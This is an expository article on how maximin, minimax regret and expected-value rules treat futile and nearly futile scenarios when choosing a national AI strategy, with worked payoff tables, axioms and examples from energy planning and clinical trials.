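# Futile scenarios in AI strategy: why minimax regret ignores them and when nearly futile ones still count

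## The decision table, three rules for choosing, and what makes a scenario futile

In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, a futile scenario is one in which every available action leads to an equally good or equally bad result. Such scenarios matter in debates over how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some participants expect catastrophe whatever anyone does and others expect AI to turn out safe without special effort. If a planner is unsure whether either group is right, how much these possibilities should count depends on the planner's rule for choosing. Three rules are common. A planner using maximin chooses the action with the best worst-case result, one using minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest, and one using expected value chooses the action with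 the highest probability-weighted average result.

### The decision table

All three rules start from a decision table, which lists actions down the side, circumstances across the top and a consequence in each cell. Savage (1972) introduces it with an omelet in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five spoiled eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer means washing a saucer but protects the other five eggs.

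In strategy, each row is an option, a course of action being compared, and the rows together form the option list. Each column is a scenario, one way the world might be that the choice does not affect. For example, nothing the cook does makes the egg rotten. Anderson and Zachary (2022) make the same assumption in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* when they analyse long-term investments in energy systems, although they note that some real decisions make a favourable future more likely.

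A numerical table also needs a payoff in each cell, a number for how good the outcome of that option is in that scenario. Suppose the country whose laboratories lead AI development has to choose a strategy, and payoffs run from 0, a catastrophe, to 100, the best outcome anyone could hope for. *Race* means building more capable systems as fast as possible. *Prepare* means continuing development while using much of its lead to work on safeguards and on alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Halt alone* means stopping without waiting for other countries to stop.

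| Option | Solvable | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 70 |
| Prepare | 80 | 50 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 10 |

In the Solvable scenario, alignment is hard but achievable. Racing leaves too little time for it, preparing achieves it, and halting avoids disaster but gives up much of the benefit. In the Rival scenario, slowing down lets a reckless competitor take the lead, so racing does best and halting alone does worst. The numbers are fictitious and only illustrate how the rules work.

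Formal models of AI competition sometimes offer only the extreme options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries competing to build artificial superintelligence. Each country either pauses completely, with a safety value of 1, or races, with a safety value of 0.85, representing a 15% risk of catastrophe. The table above also gives the planner a middle option.

Choosing the columns takes as much judgement as choosing the rows. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures, from a "Slow Burn" in which progress stalls to a "Take-Off" in which misaligned systems pose severe risks. All five leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them, which makes them suitable as columns. But the Office expects the real future to combine elements of several, whereas a decision table assumes that exactly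 one column comes true. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built its scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a multilateral safety agreement exists. These allow 512 combinations, which the team cut to roughly ten by discarding those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out that the chosen action can vary markedly with the set of scenarios, and that abstract decision theory has offered no guidance on how to draw up that set.

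### Maximin, minimax regret and expected value

Write $u(o,s)$ for the payoff of option $o$ in scenario $s$. Maximin finds the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest:

$$\max_{o}\ \min_{s}\ u(o,s)$$

The worst payoffs in the table are 20 for Race, 50 for Prepare and 10 for Halt alone, so maximin picks Prepare.

Minimax regret needs one more step. The regret of an option in a scenario is the best payoff available in that scenario minus the payoff of the option:

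$$R(o,s) = \max_{o'} u(o',s) - u(o,s)$$

Here $o'$ runs over the whole option list, so regret is always a comparison with the best option on the list in the same column. An option's maximum regret is its largest regret across all the scenarios, and the rule picks the option for which that figure is smallest:

$$\min_{o}\ \max_{s}\ R(o,s)$$

In the Solvable scenario, Prepare has the best payoff, 80, so its regret is 0. Race scores 20 there, which gives it a regret of 60, and Halt alone has a regret of 20. In the Rival scenario, Race has the best payoff, 70, so its regret is 0, while Prepare has a regret of 20 and Halt alone has a regret of 60. The maximum regret is therefore 60 for Race, 20 for Prepare and 60 for Halt alone, so minimax regret also picks Prepare.

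Savage preferred the word "loss" to "regret", because "regret" seemed "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the decision maker always finds out afterwards what the better choice would have been. Regret here is the difference between two numbers, whether or not anyone ever learns what it is.

Expected value multiplies each payoff by the probability $p(s)$ of its scenario, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total:

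$$\max_{o}\ \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(o,s)$$

If the two scenarios are equally likely, Race averages 45, Prepare 65 and Halt alone 35. All three rules choose Prepare.

| Option | Worst payoff | Maximum regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| Prepare | 50 | 20 | 65 |
| Halt alone | 10 | 60 | 35 |

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in his 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces the idea to a paper Wald published in 1939. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of Wald's book, Savage (1951) objected to maximin's pessimism and suggested the version based on regret.

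Halt alone scores below Prepare in both scenarios, so decision theorists say that Prepare dominates it. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that a chooser should remove dominated options before applying any rule. Halt alone can stay in this table, though, because it doesn't have the best payoff in either scenario and so doesn't raise any other option's regret. It would no longer be dominated if the planner added a scenario in which it beat Prepare.

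The list also leaves out lotteries, which few governments would use to settle a national strategy. Wald and Savage both let the decision maker choose among actions with a randomising device such as a coin. If the country could commit to racing with probability one quarter and preparing with probability three quarters, its expected payoff would fall 15 short of the best in either scenario, which is better than the shortfall of 20 that Prepare risks.

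Maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves its choice unchanged. Minimax regret and expected value also use the size of the gaps between payoffs, so a step from 20 to 40 must matter exactly as much as a step from 60 to 80.

### Why a planner might refuse probabilities

Expected value needs a probability for every scenario. In the example, it picks Prepare if the probability of the Rival scenario is below 75% and Race if it is above. The other two rules need no probabilities. Anderson and Zachary give this as a main reason why minimax regret is popular with public planners, since a government that favours one firm's project over another's can point to a clear procedure instead of its own guess about the future.

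The case for refusing to assign probabilities goes back to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends the distinction and thinks it may apply to AI. In an example Sunstein borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could no doubt produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Assuming equal odds does not solve the problem, because if there is no ground for any probability, there is none for one half. Sunstein calls the assumption essentially arbitrary, and the average of 65 for Prepare depends on it.

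In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this line of thought to forecasts of human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. They argue that forecasters of extinction through AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory to work from, and so rely on personal judgement. Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions. The upper-quartile expert estimate, 12%, was at least 100 times the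 lower-quartile forecaster estimate, which was close to zero.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, records two speakers who take a stricter position. They argue that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and known mechanisms, and that AI doom has neither. The asteroid case shows that at least the first requirement is too strict. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but smaller impacts and physics give the estimate a sound basis.

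Many people do assign probabilities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks it considered, where catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths. A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defended such forecasts, arguing that they make it possible to see who predicts well. Narayanan and Kapoor had a partial answer. Suppose one forecaster knows every true probability and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. A good record on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a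 forecaster handles very rare events.

Savage's later view is a warning against giving up on probabilities too readily. By the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. The original 1954 text already contained an awkward case, an even-money bet that American cars will have abandoned the internal combustion engine by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same maximum regret, so the rule, with lotteries allowed, recommends tossing a coin. Most readers in 1954 would have thought it obvious which to choose. A planner who sets probabilities aside to avoid false precision also discards whatever weak evidence there is.

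Sunstein describes a middle position, bounded uncertainty, where a probability lies somewhere in a known range. A planner who is confident only that the Rival scenario has a probability between 20% and 60% can still use expected value, because Prepare has the highest expected value throughout that range. Refusing to name a single probability matters when the range includes values on both sides of 75%, because the option with the highest expected value changes there.

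All three rules still need payoffs. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size, and that people with different values would score the same outcome differently. This is an objection to filling in the cells of the table at all, so it applies to maximin and minimax regret as much as to expected value.

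### Futile, nearly futile and responsive scenarios

A scenario is futile when every option on the list has the same payoff in it. In symbols, $s$ is futile if $u(o,s) = u(o',s)$ for every pair of options $o$ and $o'$. The definition uses only payoffs, so a planner can identify a futile scenario without any view on probabilities.

Two kinds of futile scenario matter for AI strategy. In a hopeless scenario, every strategy leads to the same catastrophe, for example because alignment is out of reach and someone builds the fatal system whatever the country does. In a default-success scenario, every strategy leads to the same good outcome, because alignment works without special effort. The table below adds both scenarios to the earlier table as new columns.

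| Option | Solvable | Rival | Default success | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

In a futile scenario, the choice makes no difference to how good the outcome is. This is different from the general assumption that the choice does not affect which scenario comes true. That assumption applies to every column, including Solvable and Rival. A bad scenario is not necessarily futile. If the three options scored 0, 5 and 30, the outcomes would all be bad, but the choice would still matter a good deal.

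Exact equality is an idealisation. In a world where alignment comes easily, a country that halted would still wait longer for new medicines, and in a hopeless world halting might buy a few years. The columns of 100s and 0s leave out such differences. Including them makes a scenario nearly futile, meaning that the options' payoffs differ only slightly, as with payoffs of 0, 1 and 3. Anderson and Zachary describe such a case, a disaster in which every decision does badly and the choice barely affects the cost.

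In a responsive scenario, the choice of option makes a large difference. A simple measure of that difference is the spread, the highest payoff in a column minus the lowest. The spread is 60 in both the Solvable and the Rival scenario, 3 in the example just given, and 0 in any futile scenario. No fixed number separates nearly futile from responsive, because a spread of 3 is small beside one of 60 but would be large if every other column in the table had a spread of 1.

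## Why a futile scenario adds no regret

Adding the Default success and Hopeless columns to the example leaves every option's maximum regret unchanged, so minimax regret still picks Prepare. The same holds for any futile scenario in any table.

### The proof

Let $f$ be a futile scenario in which every option has the payoff $k$. The best payoff available in $f$ is then also $k$, so for every option $o$

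$$R(o,f) = \max_{o'} u(o',f) - u(o,f) = k - k = 0$$

Regret is never negative, because no option can beat the best payoff in the same column. An option's maximum regret is therefore at least zero before the planner adds $f$, and adding $f$ cannot raise it because every option has zero regret there. The regrets in the example are as follows.

| Option | Solvable | Rival | Default success | Hopeless | Maximum regret |
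|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Halt alone | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The size of $k$ does not affect regret. A planner who thinks extinction is far worse than a score of 0 suggests could enter minus 1,000 throughout the Hopeless column. The best payoff there would then also be minus 1,000, so every regret in that column would still be zero. The payoff for extinction does matter in a responsive scenario, where some options lead to extinction and others avoid it.

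Randomising makes no difference either. A lottery between options that all pay $k$ also pays $k$, so racing with probability one quarter and preparing with probability three quarters still risks a shortfall of 15. If every scenario in the table is futile, every option has a maximum regret of zero and they all tie, which is correct because the choice never matters.

### Adding a constant to a column

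A futile column is a column of zeros with $k$ added to every entry, and minimax regret is indifferent to such additions in any column. Adding a constant $c$ to every payoff in scenario $s$ raises the best payoff by $c$ and each option's payoff by $c$, so the difference between them stays the same:

$$\max_{o'}\,[u(o',s)+c] - [u(o,s)+c] = R(o,s)$$

If the planner adds 30 throughout the Rival column, the payoffs become 100, 80 and 40, and the regrets remain 0, 20 and 60.

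Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules for choosing by testing them against axioms, conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet. One of these, which Milnor called column linearity, is that a bonus or penalty that does not depend on the choice should not affect it. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, calls this condition bonus invariance.

Planners often face costs that depend on the scenario but not on their decision. Anderson and Zachary give the example of a British planner deciding how much electricity generation to build when homes may or may not switch to hydrogen heating. The cost of hydrogen infrastructure is one of these costs, and it is hard to estimate. It cancels out under minimax regret, but under a rule based on total costs, the estimate could determine how many power stations to build.

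Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write maximin and minimax regret in a common form. Under both rules, the planner chooses the option $o$ that minimises the largest value of $c(s) - u(o,s)$ across scenarios $s$, where $u(o,s)$ is the option's payoff. For maximin, $c(s)$ is zero in every scenario. For minimax regret, $c(s)$ is the best payoff available in that scenario, so only the payoff differences between options within each scenario count.

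Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, think the axiom has little intuitive appeal and derive minimax regret from a different one. One reason to doubt the axiom is that a loss of 20 might seem more serious in a world that is already very bad. A planner who believes this should already have set larger gaps between low payoffs, since minimax regret treats equal gaps alike.

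### Milnor's axioms

Maximin, minimax regret, the equal-odds rule and Hurwicz's rule all satisfy several of the axioms. The equal-odds rule assigns the same probability to every scenario and compares averages, and Hurwicz's rule scores an option by a weighted mix of its best and worst payoffs. All four rank every option without cycles, and they rank one option above another if it is better in every scenario. Relabelling or reordering the rows and columns does not change their rankings, and neither does rescaling the whole table. The four rules differ on the axioms below.

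| Axiom | Requirement | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row adjunction | Adding an option does not change the ranking of the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to one column does not change the ranking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Column duplication | Listing a scenario twice does not change the ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
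| Convexity | A coin toss between two equally ranked options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Minimax regret violates row adjunction because a new option can raise the best payoff in a column, which increases the regret of the existing options. Maximin violates column linearity because it compares payoffs across columns. If the planner adds 50 to every payoff in the Solvable scenario, the worst payoff is 70 for Race and 50 for Prepare, so maximin switches to Race.

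The equal-odds rule violates column duplication because it gives every copy of a scenario its own share of the probability. If the planner splits the Rival scenario into four identical columns, Race averages 60 and Prepare 56, so the rule switches from Prepare to Race although nothing about the world has changed. Hurwicz's rule violates convexity. If one option has payoffs of 0, 100 and 0 in three scenarios and another has 0, 0 and 100, a coin toss between them has average payoffs of 0, 50 and 50, which lowers the best payoff without improving the worst.

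Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that no rule can satisfy column duplication, row adjunction and three other conditions together. The other three are that preferences form a consistent order, that swapping payoffs between two scenarios makes no difference when neither is more probable, and that an option ranks higher than another if it is better in some scenario and worse in none. Minimax regret breaks the last of these as well as row adjunction. Race and a variant that scores 65 instead of 70 in the Rival scenario both have a maximum regret of 60, so the rule ranks them equally even though Race is better in Rival and no worse elsewhere.

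In the table, the two rules that satisfy column linearity are also the two whose rankings survive any futile scenario. For equal odds, this is because the extra column adds the same amount to every option's total. But column linearity alone does not guarantee it. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) studies a rule that the economist Takashi Hayashi had earlier called maximin joy. The rule measures how far each option is above the worst payoff in its column and picks the option whose smallest margin is largest. Adding a constant to a column leaves the margins unchanged, so the rule satisfies column linearity. In the original two-scenario table, the smallest margins are 0 for Race, 40 for Prepare and 0 for Halt alone, so the rule picks Prepare. But every option has a margin of 0 in a futile scenario, so adding one reduces Prepare's smallest margin to 0 and ties all three options. Minimax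 regret avoids this because it compares each option's largest regret, which an added zero cannot change.

### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951 for choices where the evidence is too thin to support probabilities. The planner picks a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for the best payoff and gives the rest to the worst:

$$H(o) = \alpha \max_{s} u(o,s) + (1-\alpha) \min_{s} u(o,s)$$

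A weight of $\alpha = 0$ on the best payoff gives maximin. With a weight of one half, the scores in the original table are 45 for Race, 65 for Prepare and 35 for Halt alone. With both futile columns added, every option has a best payoff of 100 and a worst payoff of 0, so every option scores $100\alpha$ and the rule does not rank them. The tie requires both columns. At a weight of one half, Prepare still wins if only one is added. Race, Prepare and Halt alone score 35, 40 and 30 with only the Hopeless column, and 60, 75 and 55 with only the Default success column.

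The problem extends well beyond this formula. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post, presents a simplified version of a theorem that Hurwicz later refined with the economist Kenneth Arrow. It starts from four conditions on a ranking of options:

- The ranking is transitive.
- An option that does at least as well in every scenario ranks at least as high.
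- It does not matter which scenario carries which payoff.
- Merging two scenarios that the options do not distinguish changes nothing.

Together, these conditions imply that any two options with the same best payoff and the same worst payoff rank equally, whatever their other payoffs. So every rule that meets the four conditions ranks Race, Prepare and Halt alone equally whenever the best and worst payoffs in the table both come from futile scenarios.

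Minimax regret avoids the tie because its ranking of two options depends on the other options on the list, whereas Hurwicz's conditions apply to rankings that don't. The equal-odds rule avoids the tie by violating the merging condition. Each rule has to give up an axiom that looks desirable on its own in order to take the Solvable and Rival columns into account.

### Changes to the whole option list

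Later work on the foundations of minimax regret replaced column linearity with an axiom about a chance event that may take the decision out of the planner's hands. Suppose that with probability $p$ the chosen option takes effect as before, and otherwise some outside event settles the outcome. The event's payoff $h(s)$ may differ between scenarios but not between options. Each payoff becomes

$$p\,u(o,s) + (1-p)\,h(s)$$

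Independence requires that making this change to every option on the list at once leaves the ranking the same. Puppe and Schlag, following the statistician Herman Chernoff, describe the outside event as inevitable risk. Minimax regret satisfies independence because the best payoff in each column changes in the same way as the others, so $h(s)$ cancels and every regret is multiplied by $p$.

Suppose there is an even chance that a foreign laboratory settles the outcome whatever this country does. The payoff is 100 in the Solvable scenario and 0 in the Rival scenario.

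| Option | Solvable | Rival | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Prepare | 90 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Halt alone | 80 | 5 | 5 | 30 |

The maximum regrets halve from 60, 20 and 60 to 30, 10 and 30, and minimax regret still picks Prepare. Maximin switches to Race, although the foreign laboratory affects all three options equally. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, report more generally that independence holds for expected value and minimax regret but fails for the family of worst-case rules that includes maximin. Stoye (2011) identifies independence as the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

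This extends the result for futile scenarios from whole columns to a known chance inside every column that the choice makes no difference, provided that chance is the same in every column. If the foreign laboratory settled the outcome nine times out of ten in the Solvable scenario and never in the Rival scenario, the maximum regret of Race would fall to 6. Prepare would still have 20 and Halt alone 60, so Race would become the minimax-regret choice.

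Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, used a similar approach to derive a wider family of rules. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, a companion paper from the same year, sets out the axioms. Besides independence and a technical continuity condition, they require that the planner never choose an option if another does better in every scenario, and that options which are never uniquely best make no difference to the choice among the rest. Every rule that satisfies them depends on the payoffs only through the regrets. One branch of the family minimises

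$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,R(o,s)^{a}$$

where a larger exponent $a$ means a stronger aversion to large regrets. An exponent of 1 gives expected value, and as the exponent grows without limit the rule approaches minimax regret. A futile scenario contributes zero for any positive exponent, so planners with quite different attitudes to regret can all leave it out.

Other planners consider several probability distributions and minimize the worst expected regret among them. A futile scenario can change their choice if some of the distributions give it a higher probability than others do.

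### Counting the futures that meet a goal

Other measures share this property. Robust decision making, a planning method developed at the RAND Corporation, tests each option in a large number of simulated futures. Its users often score an option by the share of futures in which it meets a goal. If the goal in the example is a payoff of at least 50, Race meets it only in the Rival scenario, the Halt alone option only in the Solvable scenario, and Prepare in both. No option meets the goal in the Hopeless scenario, so adding that scenario leaves the counts at 1, 1 and 2. Every option meets it in the Default success scenario, so adding that one raises each count by one and Prepare still leads.

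Adding only the Hopeless column does change the shares, because Prepare now meets the goal in two out of three scenarios instead of all of them. A department that required success in, say, 90% of futures would now reject Prepare, even though its ranking has not changed. Analysts who apply such a cut-off therefore still have to decide how many hopeless futures to simulate.

Counting also ignores some scenarios that are not futile. If Race, Prepare and Halt alone scored 0, 5 and 30 in a scenario, none would reach 50, so the count would not reflect how much better Halt alone did than the others. Under minimax regret, their regrets would be 30, 25 and 0, and the maximum regret of Prepare would rise from 20 to 25.

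Dominitz and Manski warn that the chosen action can vary with the set of scenarios. Strictly futile scenarios are an exception under minimax regret, so planners who use that rule need not settle whether to list one, how probable it is or how bad it would be. For example, officials may disagree about whether alignment is impossible but agree that, if it is, every option on the list would end equally badly. They can then reach the same decision without resolving the disagreement.

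## What a hopeless scenario does to maximin

Adding the Hopeless column does change the result under maximin. With only the Solvable and Rival scenarios, the rule picks Prepare. With Hopeless included, all three options have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, even if the planner thinks the Hopeless scenario has a one-in-a-million chance.

### Ties and two-point leads

Making the Hopeless column nearly futile breaks the tie, but for a poor reason. Suppose racing brings a little comfort before the end, preparing brings less and halting brings none, so that the column's payoffs are 3, 1 and 0.

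| Option | Worst payoff without Hopeless | Worst payoff with Hopeless at 0, 0, 0 | Worst payoff with Hopeless at 3, 1, 0 | Maximum regret with Hopeless at 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| Prepare | 50 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Halt alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Maximin now picks Race because it scores two points more than Prepare in the Hopeless scenario, even though it scores 60 points less in the Solvable scenario. Payoffs of 0.03, 0.01 and 0 there would give the same result, because maximin uses only the order of the payoffs. Minimax regret still picks Prepare, since its regret in the Hopeless scenario is only 2.

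Strictly futile scenarios have a more limited effect. Let $m(o)$ be an option's worst payoff before the planner adds a column in which every option scores $k$. Its worst payoff afterwards is

$$\min\{m(o),\,k\}$$

Adding a futile scenario can create ties under maximin but can never reverse a ranking, because an option that had a higher worst payoff than another still has one at least as high. In the example, Prepare keeps its lead if $k$ is above 20, ties with Race if $k$ is above 10 but no higher than 20, and ties with both other options if $k$ is 10 or less.

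The payoff in a default-success scenario is 100, which is never an option's worst here, so the scenario doesn't affect which option maximin picks. A planner using maximin can ignore people who expect alignment to work without special effort, but not people who expect catastrophe no matter what anyone does.

### A disaster scenario in energy planning

Anderson and Zachary raise the same problem for public investment. They work with costs, so their version of maximin is minimax cost, which picks the decision whose highest cost is lowest. In their disaster scenario, every decision costs more than it would in any other scenario, so minimax cost picks whichever decision costs least there, however small the difference. They find it unreasonable to choose a decision for a tiny improvement in one scenario if this means giving up large improvements in most of the others. Minimax regret appeals to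 them partly because it gives weight to scenarios where the choice matters.

Maximin behaves like an extremely cautious expected-value planner. Suppose the planner first converts each payoff $z$ into $1-e^{-kz}$, so that gains at the bottom of the scale count for more than equal gains at the top. As $k$ grows, the worst scenario dominates the calculation, however small its probability, and the planner's choices approach those of maximin.

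In the AI example, suppose the Hopeless scenario has payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 and a probability of one in a million, and the other two scenarios split the remaining probability equally. With $k=1$, the planner picks Race. This planner would value an even chance of 0 or 100 points at about 0.7 points, which is far more cautious than most governments are.

Anderson and Zachary then compare the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three decisions, drawing all six costs independently between 0 and 1. The average cost is exactly 12/35, or about 0.3429, under minimax cost, and 0.3286 in simulation under minimax regret. The highest cost of the decision that minimax cost picks averages 16/35. Its other cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and that highest cost, so their average is three quarters of 16/35, or 12/35.

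The gap is small, but no rule could do much better than minimax regret. A planner who knew that the scenarios were equally likely and minimized the average cost would get it down to 0.325, so minimax regret removes about four fifths of the avoidable excess cost.

Independent draws rarely produce a scenario that is bad for every decision, so we can learn little about disasters from this test. If the costs in the second scenario instead all lay between 1 and 1.01, minimax cost would choose by that scenario alone, and its average cost in the first would be 0.5, the same as choosing at random. Minimax regret would nearly always pick the decision with the lowest cost in the first scenario, where its average cost would be about 0.25.

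### Savage's objection: evidence becomes worthless

Savage thought maximin on payoffs "utterly untenable for statistics" because it can lead a planner to ignore evidence. In Savage's example, a person about to use a ladder suspects it is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one scores −1 whether or not it is defective. Using it scores −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person should throw it away.

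Now suppose the person can test the ladder for free, and the test is wrong one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective, using it only when it passes has an expected payoff of minus 1.45. That is worse than the minus 1 from throwing the ladder away, so maximin still recommends throwing it away, whatever the test shows. Even with a perfect test, the two options would only tie under maximin. Relying on the imperfect test has a maximum regret of 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder away, so minimax regret recommends using the test.

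A hopeless scenario has the same effect on AI strategy. Suppose the planner can give up 1 point to run a study that reveals the true scenario, and then choose the best option for it.

| Option | Solvable | Rival | Default success | Hopeless | Worst payoff | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Prepare | 80 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Halt alone | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
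| Study first | 79 | 69 | 99 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin rules out the study because its worst payoff is −1, compared with 0 for the other options. Minimax regret selects the study because its maximum regret is 1, compared with 20 for Prepare.

Maximin rejects the study only because of the Hopeless column. Without that column, the study's worst payoff would be 69, against 50 for Prepare, and maximin would accept the study at any price below 20. When the column is included, maximin rejects the study at any price above zero, because knowing that the situation is hopeless does not improve it.

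Savage describes a coin game that shows the problem without a catastrophe. Three coins are either one penny and two dimes or one dime and two pennies. A player guesses whether the odd coin is a penny or a dime and loses 8 for a wrong guess. Looking at one coin first costs 1. The player also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

The tax and the bonus do not depend on the player's decisions, so they cancel out under minimax regret. Without looking, the player's best option is to toss a coin to decide the guess, which has an expected regret of 4. Looking at a randomly chosen coin and guessing the opposite has an expected regret of 1 plus a third of 8, or about 3.67, so the player pays to look. Under maximin, the tax determines the player's choice. The best payoff the player can guarantee is minus 10, and only guessing "penny" without looking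 guarantees it.

Another example that Savage discusses comes from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A person watches $n$ tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, $p$, is unknown, and then announces a forecast $q$ for the next toss. The fine is $(1-q)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $q^2$ if it lands tails, which gives an expected payoff of

$$-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, which is largest when the coin is fair. A forecast of one half limits the expected fine to 1/4 whatever the coin's bias, so maximin recommends it even after a thousand heads in a row. The regret is only the first term, $(q-p)^2$. The minimax-regret forecast uses the tosses, and after 100 of them its maximum expected regret is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting one half.

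Maximin and minimax regret agree when the best available payoff is the same in every scenario, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. According to Savage, Wald regarded such problems as typical, which made the difference between the rules easy to overlook. In the AI example, the best payoffs differ across the scenarios, at 80, 70, 100 and 0.

### Choosing treatments from trial data

Economists who study how to choose medical treatments and public policies from trial data have found the same two failures. Savage complained in 1951 that maximin can make any amount of experimentation irrelevant, but he did not develop the point. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied minimax-regret choice with data from a randomised experiment. As Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, the 2004 paper showed that maximin ignores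 the trial data, whatever they are.

The argument is simplest when the effect of the existing treatment is known. Suppose it cures 60% of patients, and a new treatment might cure any percentage. Never adopting the new treatment guarantees a 60% cure rate. Any rule that adopts it after some trial results will sometimes adopt a treatment that cures only 59%, because even a poor treatment can do well in a trial by luck. Such a rule therefore guarantees less than 60%, so maximin keeps the existing treatment even if every patient in the trial recovers.

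In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2026), Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye prove a more general version, in which the result of the existing policy can be uncertain as long as its worst case can occur in a scenario where the new policy is no better. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) adopts minimax regret because under maximin the best rule is never to approve a new policy.

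If the effects of both treatments are unknown, maximin can fail because all the options tie, as they do in the AI example. Suppose it is possible that neither treatment cures anyone. Every rule then has a worst cure rate of zero, so maximin ranks all rules equally, even one that always picks the treatment that did worse in the trial. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2026) explains that this happens whenever a scenario gives the lowest possible result regardless of the choice. It credits the observation to earlier work, including Manski's 2004 paper and Stoye (2009), *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*.

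Minimax regret gives more useful advice than maximin in these settings. A scenario in which neither treatment works is futile and adds no regret. Stoye finds that minimax regret often comes close to the rule of picking the treatment with the better average result in the trial, though the two can differ considerably when samples are small. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recommends that rule to doctors as an approximation.

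### Breaking the tie with the next-worst payoff

Defenders of maximin can break ties with a second rule. Savage, following Wald, suggests discarding any tied option that another option dominates. In the example, this removes Halt alone but leaves Race and Prepare tied.

Leximin goes further. It compares the options' worst payoffs, then their second-worst payoffs if the worst are equal, and so on. With the Hopeless column at 0, 0, 0 and the Default success column included, the payoffs in ascending order are:

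| Option | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Prepare | 0 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Halt alone | 0 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

Leximin picks Prepare because it has the highest second-worst payoff. Strictly futile scenarios never change a leximin ranking, because each one adds the same payoff to every option's list. The option that was ahead where two lists first differed stays ahead.

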